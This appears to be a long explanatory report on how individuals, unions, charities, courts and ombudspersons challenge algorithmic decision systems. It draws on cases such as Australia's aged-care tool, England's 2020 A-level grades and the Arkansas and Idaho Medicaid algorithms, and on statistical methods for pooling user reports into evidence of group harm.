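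Complaints played a larger part in aged care. Since November 2025, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has helped decide how much government-funded help older Australians receive at home. It can also affect how people and the government share the costs, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. Families and assessors made hundreds of complaints. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported in April that the Ombudsman was examining the complaints but not the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, objected in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that this risked missing the central issue.

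The Ombudsman examined the tool in a report published in October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the health department had run the tool unreasonably, because assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to let people seek a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, more than a year after the tool was introduced.

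Ombudspersons elsewhere are also addressing AI. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) concerns the outside experts who evaluate bids for EU money. If an expert keeps no record of using AI, a rejected bidder has little chance of proving that AI affected the result. Britain's main ombudsman for central government has traditionally had to wait for a complaint, but an official review is considering whether ombudspersons should investigate systemic problems more actively. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Ombudsman Review* argues that individual complaints put ombudspersons in a unique position to spot early signs of failure.

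### Complaining to a regulator

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been broken can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, as has the right to an explanation in Article 86. The complainant can be an organisation and does not have to be personally affected, so a union or charity could submit one complaint about a system used on thousands of people.

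The authority has to take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle anyone to a decision or a remedy. People who complain under the GDPR have a stronger position because they can go to court if the data protection authority tells them nothing for three months. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so a complaint about biased hiring software may have to wait. But an applicant could already complain about software that reads emotions from candidates' faces, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work and the European Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment.

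In Britain, organisations that represent users or the public have been able to bring "super-complaints" to Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, since 31 December 2025. A complaint must concern something about online services that causes, or could cause, significant harm. It should normally involve more than one service, but Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single service if the matter is especially important or affects very many people. A children's charity could use this route to challenge recommendation algorithms that promote self-harm videos, without finding a child willing to complain. The Act covers social networks, search engines and some chatbots, but not software that screens job applicants or benefit claims.

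Regulators can also let complaints pile up. In June 2026, critics threatened to sue Britain's data protection regulator, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the critics compared its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its own complaint body, the Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021. The Board hears appeals from users who have already appealed to Meta. Meta pays for it through a trust meant to protect the Board's independence. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. The Board can only make recommendations on wider policy, which Meta must answer but can refuse.

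One of the Oversight Board's first cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer, which Meta's software had removed because the photographs showed nipples. Meta restored the post once the Board took up the case. The Board still issued a decision and recommended that Meta improve its software's recognition of text in images so that it could identify such posts as health information. Meta later reported changes that sent more of these posts to human reviewers, so one user's appeal also helped people who had never complained.

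The Board therefore resembles a court when it rules on a post and an ombudsperson when it advises on policy, but it lacks some of an ombudsperson's powers. It depends on Meta for information, and in 2021 it said the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. It also chooses its cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. In 2022 it received more than a million appeals and published about a dozen decisions.

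The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for a single unwelcome ruling, but Meta still decides how much to contribute in future and which products the Board may review. When Meta loosened its hateful speech rules in January 2025, the Board criticised it for acting hastily. A public ombudsperson also depends on government money, but parliament usually sets the office's powers by law, so the agencies it investigates cannot change them on their own.

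### Would a dedicated AI ombudsperson help?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and fairness. The same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the UK explore the idea of an AI ombudsman for people harmed by AI.

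Such an office could employ staff who can test a model, which a general ombudsperson may not have. If it covered private companies, it could also notice when the same fault affected customers of different insurers, or of different companies that supply software to employers. The job applicant from the opening example could complain to it without first working out whether the employer or the developer was to blame.

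The usual objection is that organisations ignore recommendations they do not have to follow. Civil Liberties Australia told the Senate committee that an ombudsman is effective only if the office is tough and the agency is open to changing its mind, and that a bill to strengthen the Commonwealth Ombudsman guaranteed neither. The Dutch families' long wait supports the objection. But in the robodebt case the department accepted all eight recommendations. They included clearer letters and better phone support but not an end to averaging, so making them binding would not have stopped the unlawful scheme.

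Legal obligations are not always obeyed either. Australia's employment department failed to carry out an act of Parliament for more than three years. Pi and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI did not pay European fines, since it had no office or assets in the EU that authorities could seize.

An ombudsperson for AI would benefit at least as much from better access to information. The Royal Commission recommended that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that his staff be able to search agencies' records directly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Matthew Groves, a law professor, called the bill containing these changes "a small and sensible step". Investigators would probably also need permission to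 run test cases through a learned model, because its records may not show why it treats one person differently from another.

Some ombudspersons have binding powers. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank or insurer to compensate a customer, up to a limit, and the decision binds the company if the customer accepts it. An AI ombudsperson could have the same power over individual losses and could refer disputed questions of law to a court or tribunal, whose answer would apply to the whole system. Glenn had a power of referral in 2017, and if he had used it, a tribunal might have ruled on averaging two years before the Amato case.

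## Whether a successful challenge changes the system

Suppose the 32 older applicants from the opening example win. The employer might pay each of them €1,000 and keep the software, or scrap the software and pay nobody. It might require every hiring tool to pass a test for age gaps before it is used. Or it might publish a statement about fairness and carry on as before.

Pi and colleagues similarly divide the outcomes of real disputes into four kinds: a remedy for the people affected, a change to the system or its withdrawal, a policy or institutional change that extends beyond one system, and little or no change. One dispute can produce several of these, in any order. For example, Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, although the families suing it over harm to teenagers had not yet won anything.

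A challenge can also change the system without helping the people it was meant for. If the employer scraps the software and goes back to recruiters who prefer younger people, the older applicants are no better off.

### Forty-three disputes compared

Pi and colleagues found their 87 candidate disputes in news coverage, two earlier academic collections and the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. They searched the database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue". They stopped at 43 cases, when further cases added no new kinds of challenger, response or outcome. One researcher coded every case and two others checked half each. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source.

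The study distinguishes four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually act after suffering a loss. Public-interest groups support them, or act alone when a harm is spread too thinly for any one person to sue. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees sometimes object before any harm has occurred. Regulators count as challengers when they lack the power to give orders because of gaps in the law or their jurisdiction, as happened to the European authorities that fined Clearview AI.

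Organisations usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six groups:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal made the airline compensate him anyway.
- They denied or played down the harm. An executive of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which had given out weight-loss tips.
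- They tried to limit who could challenge them, when or where, for example by arguing that a law did not apply to them.
- They defended the algorithm as better than human judgement, or blamed the people using it.
- They withheld information. In Peculiar, Missouri, non-disclosure agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about a planned data centre.
- They made small concessions or played for time. Amazon's French warehouse business appealed against a €32 million fine for monitoring its workers and continued the practice in the meantime.

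Sixteen of the 43 cases in the study's appendix ended with an organisation abandoning the contested system or project, and five more ended with a technical repair. Only seven cases brought affected people compensation or restored what they had lost. Of the 21 cases in which the system changed, 16 have no such remedy on record.

These figures do not show that about half of all challenges change the system, because the study relies on public sources and misses complaints that an organisation quietly ignored or settled. The two academic collections also dealt partly with decisions to discontinue algorithms, which probably makes withdrawals look more common than they are. Some of the coding is generous too. The Idaho case described below counts as an abandonment, although the state was still using the contested tool in 2025.

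Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the outcomes. Challengers did better when the harm was tangible and they could trace it to a particular organisation, when they formed a visible coalition, when giving in was easy because an alternative was available, when somebody had the power to enforce a decision, and when they presented their case as part of a wider pattern. The researchers argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, and that enforcement matters most after a formal win.

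Two protests by Google's staff illustrate the point about cost. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and within about three months Google said it would not renew the contract. Since 2021 employees have protested without success against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that bars Google from halting the service because of a boycott. But Google's attitude to military work may also have changed, and two cases are too few to separate the two explanations. All five factors are best treated as hypotheses, because Pi and colleagues drew them from the same disputes the factors are meant to explain.

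### England's A-level grades

England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. These exams largely decide who goes to which university. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, mainly so that each school's results resembled those of earlier years. A strong student could therefore have their grade lowered because earlier students at their school had done poorly.

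Results came out on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40 per cent of grades, and state schools suffered disproportionately. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and lawyers threatened to sue, and on 17 August the government went back to the teachers' grades.

All five factors favoured the students. They could see the harm on a results slip and knew who had caused it, and they had parents, teachers and the press on their side. The government already held the teachers' grades, and ministers could reverse the policy without waiting for a court. Universities were allocating places that week, so a slow answer would have done little to help.

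The reversal created new problems. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find places for students they had just rejected.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people to wash, dress and stay in their own homes. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until January 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) instead. Nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut sharply. Officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than people and pointed out that some recipients had gained hours.

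That May, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs sued the department in federal court, as Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016). A hearing officer overturned the cut to Ledgerwood's hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, but everyone else's hours still depended on the algorithm. So in January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, arguing that the department had adopted the new method without properly notifying the public.

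The seven plaintiffs said the algorithm had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A temporary order restored their hours in February 2017. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit* reports that another advocacy group objected that the order did nothing for thousands of others. In May 2018, two years after the first lawsuit, Judge Wendell Griffen ordered the department to stop using the algorithm, which by then set the hours of about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018).

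Griffen based the order on the lack of public notice. He did not have to decide whether the algorithm measured people's needs correctly, so the department could in principle bring it back after announcing the rules properly. The department could not simply return to the old method, because a federal official had told the state that nurses could not use their discretion to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The Arkansas plaintiffs therefore lacked the kind of ready alternative that had benefited the students in England.

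In 2019 the state introduced a different assessment. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought RUGs, reports that the new system found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost it before they could appeal. The figure does not show how many of these decisions were wrong. But people who had kept some hours under RUGs and then lost all of them gained little from its removal.

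More lawsuits followed. *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023) reports that the department also promised changes to prevent improper cuts. By then the dispute had lasted seven years and produced every kind of success in Pi and colleagues' scheme, though at different times and for different people.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

The Idaho case is older and still unfinished. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Idaho's health department cut many of these adults' budgets and refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on 18 January 2012. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the branch won an injunction that stopped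 the cuts and forced the state to publish the formula.

The plaintiffs argued that nobody can fairly contest a cut without knowing the reason for it. They did not have to prove what the correct budgets would have been. In March 2016 the federal court agreed that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their right to due process. Under a settlement approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace the tool, aiming to do so in about two years. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the settlement covered about 4,000 people and everyone who would join the programme later.

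The department missed the target and then a court deadline of June 2022. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) explains that the department had chosen a replacement, SIS-A, on the advice of a working group that included the ACLU. It then learned that the terms of federal pandemic funding would require it to run the old and new tools side by side until March 2024. It decided to wait and did not ask the court for more time.

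Meanwhile the plaintiffs had asked to see the SIS-A manual, and its publisher had refused. *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (ACLU of Idaho, 2025) quotes the judge's August 2023 ruling that using the tool while hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, so the plaintiffs lost the replacement tool they had been waiting for.

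In March 2025 the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held the department in contempt. He thought the decision was close because the department had made serious efforts, and he ordered it only to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He refused to change the interim rules because that would probably delay the new tool further. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

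The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare as back at "square one". It also suggests that the state could save money by withdrawing funds it approved in 2022 for better services under the settlement. The department published a final recommendation for a new tool in February 2026 and information about a pilot in October, nearly fifteen years after the lawsuit began.

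Judged by its effect on the plaintiffs' budgets, the case nevertheless succeeded years ago. While they wait, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, and they can ask for more if their health or safety requires it. Replacing the disputed tool matters more to people who joined the programme later, because they have no budget from before the tool to fall back on.

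### Speed and powers compared

The table sets the Hollywood writers' and POLITICO journalists' route, bargaining, beside the other three, with one dated case for each.

| Channel | Who can start it | What it can force into the open | What it can order | Time from first complaint to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and arbitration | A union that represents the staff | Information relevant to the talks or to a grievance | An arbitrator can stop a breach of contract and award lost pay | POLITICO: August 2024 to May 2026, 21 months |
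| Class action | A few affected people with a lawyer and a legal claim | Documents, data and testimony, unless privileged or outside the defendant's control | A court can award money and, in some cases, order a change of practice | Workday: sued in February 2023, no change ordered after 45 months |
| Ombudsperson | Anyone affected, free of charge, and often the office itself | An agency's files and explanations, which the office can publish | Usually nothing, only recommendations | Robodebt: late 2016 to November 2019, about three years, and then because of court cases |
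| Public protest | Anyone | Nothing directly | Nothing, though it can make refusal costly | A-levels: 13 to 17 August 2020, four days |

Protest looks quick here because the A-level dispute was among the fastest successes that Pi and colleagues found, but one case cannot show how fast a channel normally is. The same study records no real change after a campaign against facial recognition in Hyderabad, or after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

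The channels differ more consistently in their powers than in their speed. Protesters cannot force anyone to release documents, so protest works best when people can already see what went wrong. In Idaho, people saw their budgets fall, but they needed a court order to find out how the state had calculated them. The channels also reinforce one another. The threat of a lawsuit added to the pressure over A-levels, and in Arkansas, evidence the plaintiffs obtained through discovery showed that the algorithm did not account properly for some medical conditions.

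### When the contested version is gone

Developers of large AI models now replace them every few months. At one new version every four months, a supplier would have released five between the first POLITICO grievance and the agreement to shut down Report-Builder, and eleven since Derek Mobley sued Workday.

Such delays hardly affect compensation, which depends on what the old version did to people, but they do much more to weaken a demand to correct the system. Proof that version 3 rejected too many older applicants is weak evidence about version 8, which may have lost the fault, kept it or acquired a different one. If the company answers that it has already fixed the problem, the challengers have to gather new evidence to check. They may not even be able to test the old version if nobody kept a copy of it and its records.

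Delay is a smaller problem when the challenged system changes slowly. Idaho was still using the contested budget tool thirteen years after the lawsuit began. Public agencies often keep a formula for years because replacing one takes money, consultation and sometimes a new law. Delay does most harm to people challenging software that the supplier can update overnight.

However, a rule or precedent can outlast any version of a system. POLITICO's notice clause applies whichever model a tool runs on. In Idaho, the court first objected to a secret formula, then applied the same principle to the manual for the proposed replacement before the state had used the replacement to set any budgets. Such a rule or precedent may help people assessed by the next system more than a corrected formula would.

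But somebody has to enforce the rule each time. The Arkansas department lost in federal court in 2016 over the notices it sent to people whose care it was cutting. After it replaced RUGs, lawyers sued again, alleging its notices were still inadequate. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, their client, Jacquelyn Dearmore, was a 71-year-old with leukaemia whose care the new assessment had reduced from 33 hours a week to 24. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that cutting care before an appeal was illegal.

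Rules can also weaken over time. In 2019 San Francisco banned its agencies from using any facial recognition product, present or future. In 2024 a lawsuit accused the police of using outsiders to evade the ban, and voters relaxed the city's controls on police surveillance. Pi and colleagues therefore advise challengers to plan for enforcement as a separate stage that begins after they win.

Challengers can ask for remedies that would still apply if the system is replaced. The older applicants could demand that the employer test any candidate-ranking tool for gaps between age groups, before its first use and after every update, and keep the records needed to check the results. They could also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. In Idaho, an early injunction protected people's budgets for more than a decade while the state failed to replace the tool. The temporary order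 in Arkansas came within weeks, but it covered only the seven people who had asked for it.

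## Pooled reports: from many complaints to evidence about a system

Before people can challenge a system as a group, someone has to notice that their cases have something in common. Australia's Ombudsman could see the pattern in robodebt complaints because staff counted them separately. Aggregated individual reporting (AIR) would make such counting routine for AI. An AIR mechanism collects reports about one system from the people it affects, pools them over time and ties the result to action.

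*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism with three essential parts. First, individuals report specific experiences with a system, such as one rejection. Second, analysts study the reports together, continuing as new ones arrive, to learn how the system behaves. Third, whoever runs the mechanism acts when the analysis produces certain results. For example, if rejected job applicants reported on hiring software, a large enough gap between age groups might trigger an audit.

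The company that supplies the software could run the reporting mechanism. It knows when it changed the software and can repair it, but it can also withhold embarrassing results. An employer that uses the software could run the mechanism instead, and then press the supplier for changes or stop using the product. An outsider, such as a charity or a regulator, is freer to publish what it finds, but it knows little beyond what people report. Unless it has legal powers, it must rely on the press or the courts to get anything changed.

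### What other collections leave out

The best-known collections of AI failures are incident databases, which mostly gather news stories about many different systems. One is the AI Incident Database, where Pi and colleagues found some of their disputes. Researchers can count its entries by year or type of harm, but they cannot work out how often a particular product goes wrong. Databases built from news are also more likely to include dramatic events reported in English than slow or widely spread harms, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

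A rising count can mean that a system has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One entry can cover many conversations, so their estimate of recorded cases of harm rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. These figures do not show whether chatbots became more dangerous, and most of the increase seems to come from three entries that summarise many people's experiences, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

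*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers AI agents, similarly warns that its 336 main records are not failure rates, though they can suggest what developers should test.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find faults, usually lead to repairs one fault at a time. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for developers to protect independent researchers who report flaws and to build shared ways of handling the reports. One good report may be enough to close a security hole, but the older applicants would need more than one, because a single rejection doesn't show whether age played a part.

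Companies also analyse how people use their products. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, groups conversations with its chatbot Claude by subject, which can reveal unexpected uses. But a conversation may not show that the user thought something had gone wrong, and a rejected applicant has no conversation with the hiring software for anyone to analyse.

People also complain about AI on social media, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts these posts to find new harms before officials or journalists have documented them. Public complaints can work quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. However, Dai and colleagues observe that the posts people share most tend to be funny or shocking. A complaint about a misread date on a CV would probably not spread as widely.

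### What a group's share of reports can show

Suppose a charity collects reports from people who think a particular hiring system rejected them unfairly, and 36 per cent of the reports come from older applicants. If older people make up 20 per cent of all applicants, their share of the reports is 1.8 times their share of applicants. The system may be harming them more often, or they may be more likely to complain.

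In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers show what the charity can conclude if it is willing to set a limit on the second explanation. By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation among reports equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate:

share of reports ÷ share of applicants = reports per group member ÷ reports per applicant

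Reports per person are harms per person multiplied by reports per harm. The right-hand side is therefore the product of two ratios:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's reports per harm divided by the average reports per harm. If over-representation is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then relative risk is at least β/b.

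Suppose the charity has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them older, and receives 500 reports, 180 of them from older applicants. Suppose also that the software wrongly rejects 2,000 people, so there is one report for every four wrongful rejections. If older applicants are at most 1.2 times as likely as average to report a wrongful rejection, their 180 reports represent at least 600 wrongful rejections. That is at least 30 per cent of older applicants, compared with 20 per cent of all applicants, so their relative risk is at least 1.8/1.2, or 1.5.

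But if older applicants might be twice as likely to report, the same 180 reports could represent only 360 wrongful rejections, or 18 per cent of the group. The bound falls to 1.8/2, or 0.9, so the charity has not shown any excess risk.

The charity needs to know the age mix of all applicants, which it would probably have to get from the employer or the supplier. It does not need the total number of wrongful rejections, because that number cancels out. The age mix is much less information than the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* wanted, since the charity does not have to see what the software did with each application. Finding b is harder, because the charity cannot work it out from the reports alone.

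### Checking after every report

So far the example has treated 36 per cent as exact, but a high share in the first few dozen reports might be due to chance. The charity could wait for a fixed number of reports and test once. But if the software is harmful, more people suffer during the wait, so the charity would rather check after every report.

Each check is another chance for a false alarm. A standard test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the charity runs it once, but about 14 per cent if the charity runs it at five evenly spaced points. If the charity repeats it forever, a false alarm is certain. Sequential tests limit the risk over the whole period, however often the charity checks.

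One test that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. Suppose the charity wants to know whether older applicants send more than 30 per cent of reports, which corresponds to a β of 1.5. It starts with an imaginary €1 and bets on each new report. For example, it might multiply its money by 1.21 if the report comes from an older applicant and by 0.91 if it does not. These bets break even on average if the true share is 30 per cent and lose money on average if it is lower. If the share is 30 per cent or lower, the charity's chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20, however many reports it bets on. The charity can therefore conclude that the share is above 30 per cent if it reaches €20.

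If the true share were 36 per cent, those bets would take about 360 reports to reach €20. The researchers' version adjusts the bet size as reports arrive.

The charity may also want to check women, disabled applicants and many other groups. With 30 independent groups and a 5 per cent risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be nearly 80 per cent. The usual solution, a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted risk by the number of groups, which raises the target from €20 to €600. Because the winnings compound, the charity would need about 770 reports to reach €600, little more than twice as many as for one group.

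### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Medical researchers have since established that the vaccines raise the risk among young men. Dai and colleagues took the reports in the order they arrived in 2021 and checked 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10 per cent risk of any false alarm.

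They set β at 2, assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. With β at 3, it needed 80 and 302 reports, respectively. Studies later confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

Hindsight made this easier because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, although doctors had warned of myocarditis in case studies by early 2021. The researchers had to estimate how many young men had received a vaccine, because the official figures gave age and sex separately.

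Their second experiment used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. The Markup, a news organisation, had found racial disparities in loan approvals that remained after it took applicants' finances into account. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. These applicants had no reporting system, so the researchers simulated one in which only people who were refused a loan sent reports. They checked 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

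The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed to identify a first group, under three assumptions about who would complain.

| Who reports a refusal | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| People with healthier finances are likelier to report | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone reports | 519 | 9,977 |
| People with weaker finances are likelier to report | 403 | 4,629 |

The groups the test identified had, on average, suffered harm at between 1.65 and 1.98 times the average rate. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait between 11 and 26 times as long, and in one of the 100 runs used to calculate the highest figure, the test had still found nothing after 40,000 reports. An administrator who allows for large differences in reporting may therefore have to wait a long time, and a small charity might never receive enough reports.

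A faster test, whose guarantee is only approximate, can flag groups too early. With β at 1.6 and people with weaker finances more likely to report, it needed only 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had been harmed at just 1.05 times the average rate.

When people with weaker finances were more likely to report, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. In that case, even a β of 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67. The betting test still found groups that lenders had treated badly, but the researchers could confirm this only because they had the complete loan data, which an outside administrator would not have.

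### Which reports led to action

The myocarditis reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Food and Drug Administration. Patients can report to it, and manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. Officials continually look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. In 1999, after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants, they advised doctors to suspend use of a new rotavirus vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Such reports rarely prove that a vaccine caused the illness, but they prompt an investigation by agencies that can change medical advice.

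The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also collects complaints, but it mainly passes each one to the bank or lender, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues write in their paper on AIR that they know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing the complaints together. This may understate the complaints' influence, since the bureau has said that they inform its enforcement work, and outsiders seldom learn what prompted an investigation. Academics have found worrying patterns in the same database, so the data would support more analysis. When complaints are handled one by one, a customer who gets a fee refunded may be satisfied while the bank goes on charging everyone else, much as Centrelink corrected individual debts but kept averaging incomes.

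Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, had no power over YouTube, but in 2020 it released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) analyses 3,362 reports, 71 per cent of them about videos that YouTube had recommended. That share alone proves little, because YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for at least 70 per cent of viewing time. But Mozilla also had data on what its volunteers watched, and they reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching.

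The reports still reflected the volunteers' opinions. Research assistants estimated that only about 12 per cent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under YouTube's own guidelines. YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm as a result.

Ride-hail drivers in Colorado had more success, partly because their union already had a use for the data. A transparency bill it supported had failed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' figures over drivers' stories. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they built with the union so it could collect its own figures. Drivers connect their Uber accounts, and FairFare copies their trip records and calculates Uber's share of each fare, excluding tips.

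The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed records of 76,625 trips. Uber kept 30 per cent on average. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed 55 per cent, but the true figure for them was 33, so the pooled records showed that they had overestimated Uber's share, while also supporting their complaint. In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed a transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75. Since February 2025 it has required ride-hail companies to show on one screen what the passenger paid and what the driver received, but it doesn't limit the company's share.

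Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with "direct legislative impact", but its creators, Calacci and colleagues, claim less and cannot trace any wording in the law to their data. Their evidence comes from interviews with two organisers who hoped to keep working with them, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union. The organisers said the figures had helped them in negotiations. Averages hid the individual trips on which Uber kept 80 per cent or more, which the organisers found particularly persuasive.

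One of the main problems with complaints is that they depend on which trips annoyed drivers. FairFare also avoids this, because it collects all available Uber trips from drivers who connect their accounts. Its results still depend on which drivers join, and the union recruited its own members, who may differ from other drivers.

Outsiders may also struggle to keep such tools running. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped delivery workers spot underpayment, no longer exists. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many outside audits, which often end when the money runs out.

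A hospital is better placed to get a product changed, because it can complain as a customer. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback at a large American hospital system on software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Doctors had used one product in 50,123 appointments and sent written comments on 467 of them. Of the comments related to safety, 18.5 per cent concerned medication, including wrong names and doses. These comments give the hospital specific faults to raise with the supplier, but the study does not report any resulting changes to the software.

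### When the people harmed do not report

Only 55 of the hospital's 470 doctors sent written comments, and one of them sent 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to have come largely from one specialist. The group remained when the researchers limited each doctor to 10 comments. The comments show that the scribe made mistakes in sleep medicine, but they don't show that it made more there than elsewhere. The other 415 doctors may have had no problems, or they may have corrected the notes without telling anyone.

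RegretsReporter had similar gaps. Mozilla says 37,380 people installed it, but only 1,662 filed a report. Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 of every 10,000 videos they watched, compared with 11.0 in English-speaking countries. Mozilla concluded that YouTube had a bigger problem in other languages, but acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting were one possible explanation. The difference would disappear if volunteers in non-English-speaking countries were simply 1.6 times as likely to report a bad video.

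The β/b bound protects a company from blame when one group complains more readily than others, but it does not correct for a group that complains less. Suppose the software wrongly rejects older applicants at twice the average rate, but they are half as likely as average to report it. Their share of reports will then match their share of applicants, and the test is not designed to raise an alarm in that case, however many reports arrive.

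City governments face this problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees and flooded streets. Dai and colleagues cite research by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, who found substantial geographical and socio-economic differences in how quickly residents of New York and Chicago reported similar incidents. A city that simply follows the reports will therefore neglect some neighbourhoods.

Liu and colleagues measured these differences without an independent record of every fallen tree. The first report establishes that a tree has fallen, and the speed at which other residents report the same tree shows how readily people in that neighbourhood complain. The method could work for a chatbot fault that many users encounter, but not for a rejection letter, which only one person receives.

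Agostini, Pierson and Garg used the fact that floods usually affect neighbouring areas together. If people all around a street report flooding, that street has probably flooded too, even if nobody there reported it. An analyst could similarly look for applicants who didn't complain but resemble those who did, though the analyst would have to assume that the software treats similar people alike.

The charity could also contact a random sample of rejected applicants, including people who had never complained, and have someone review their files. This would show how often each group reports a wrongful rejection and measure wrongful rejections directly, so the charity would no longer need the β/b bound. Reports would still be an easy way to decide which system to sample first.

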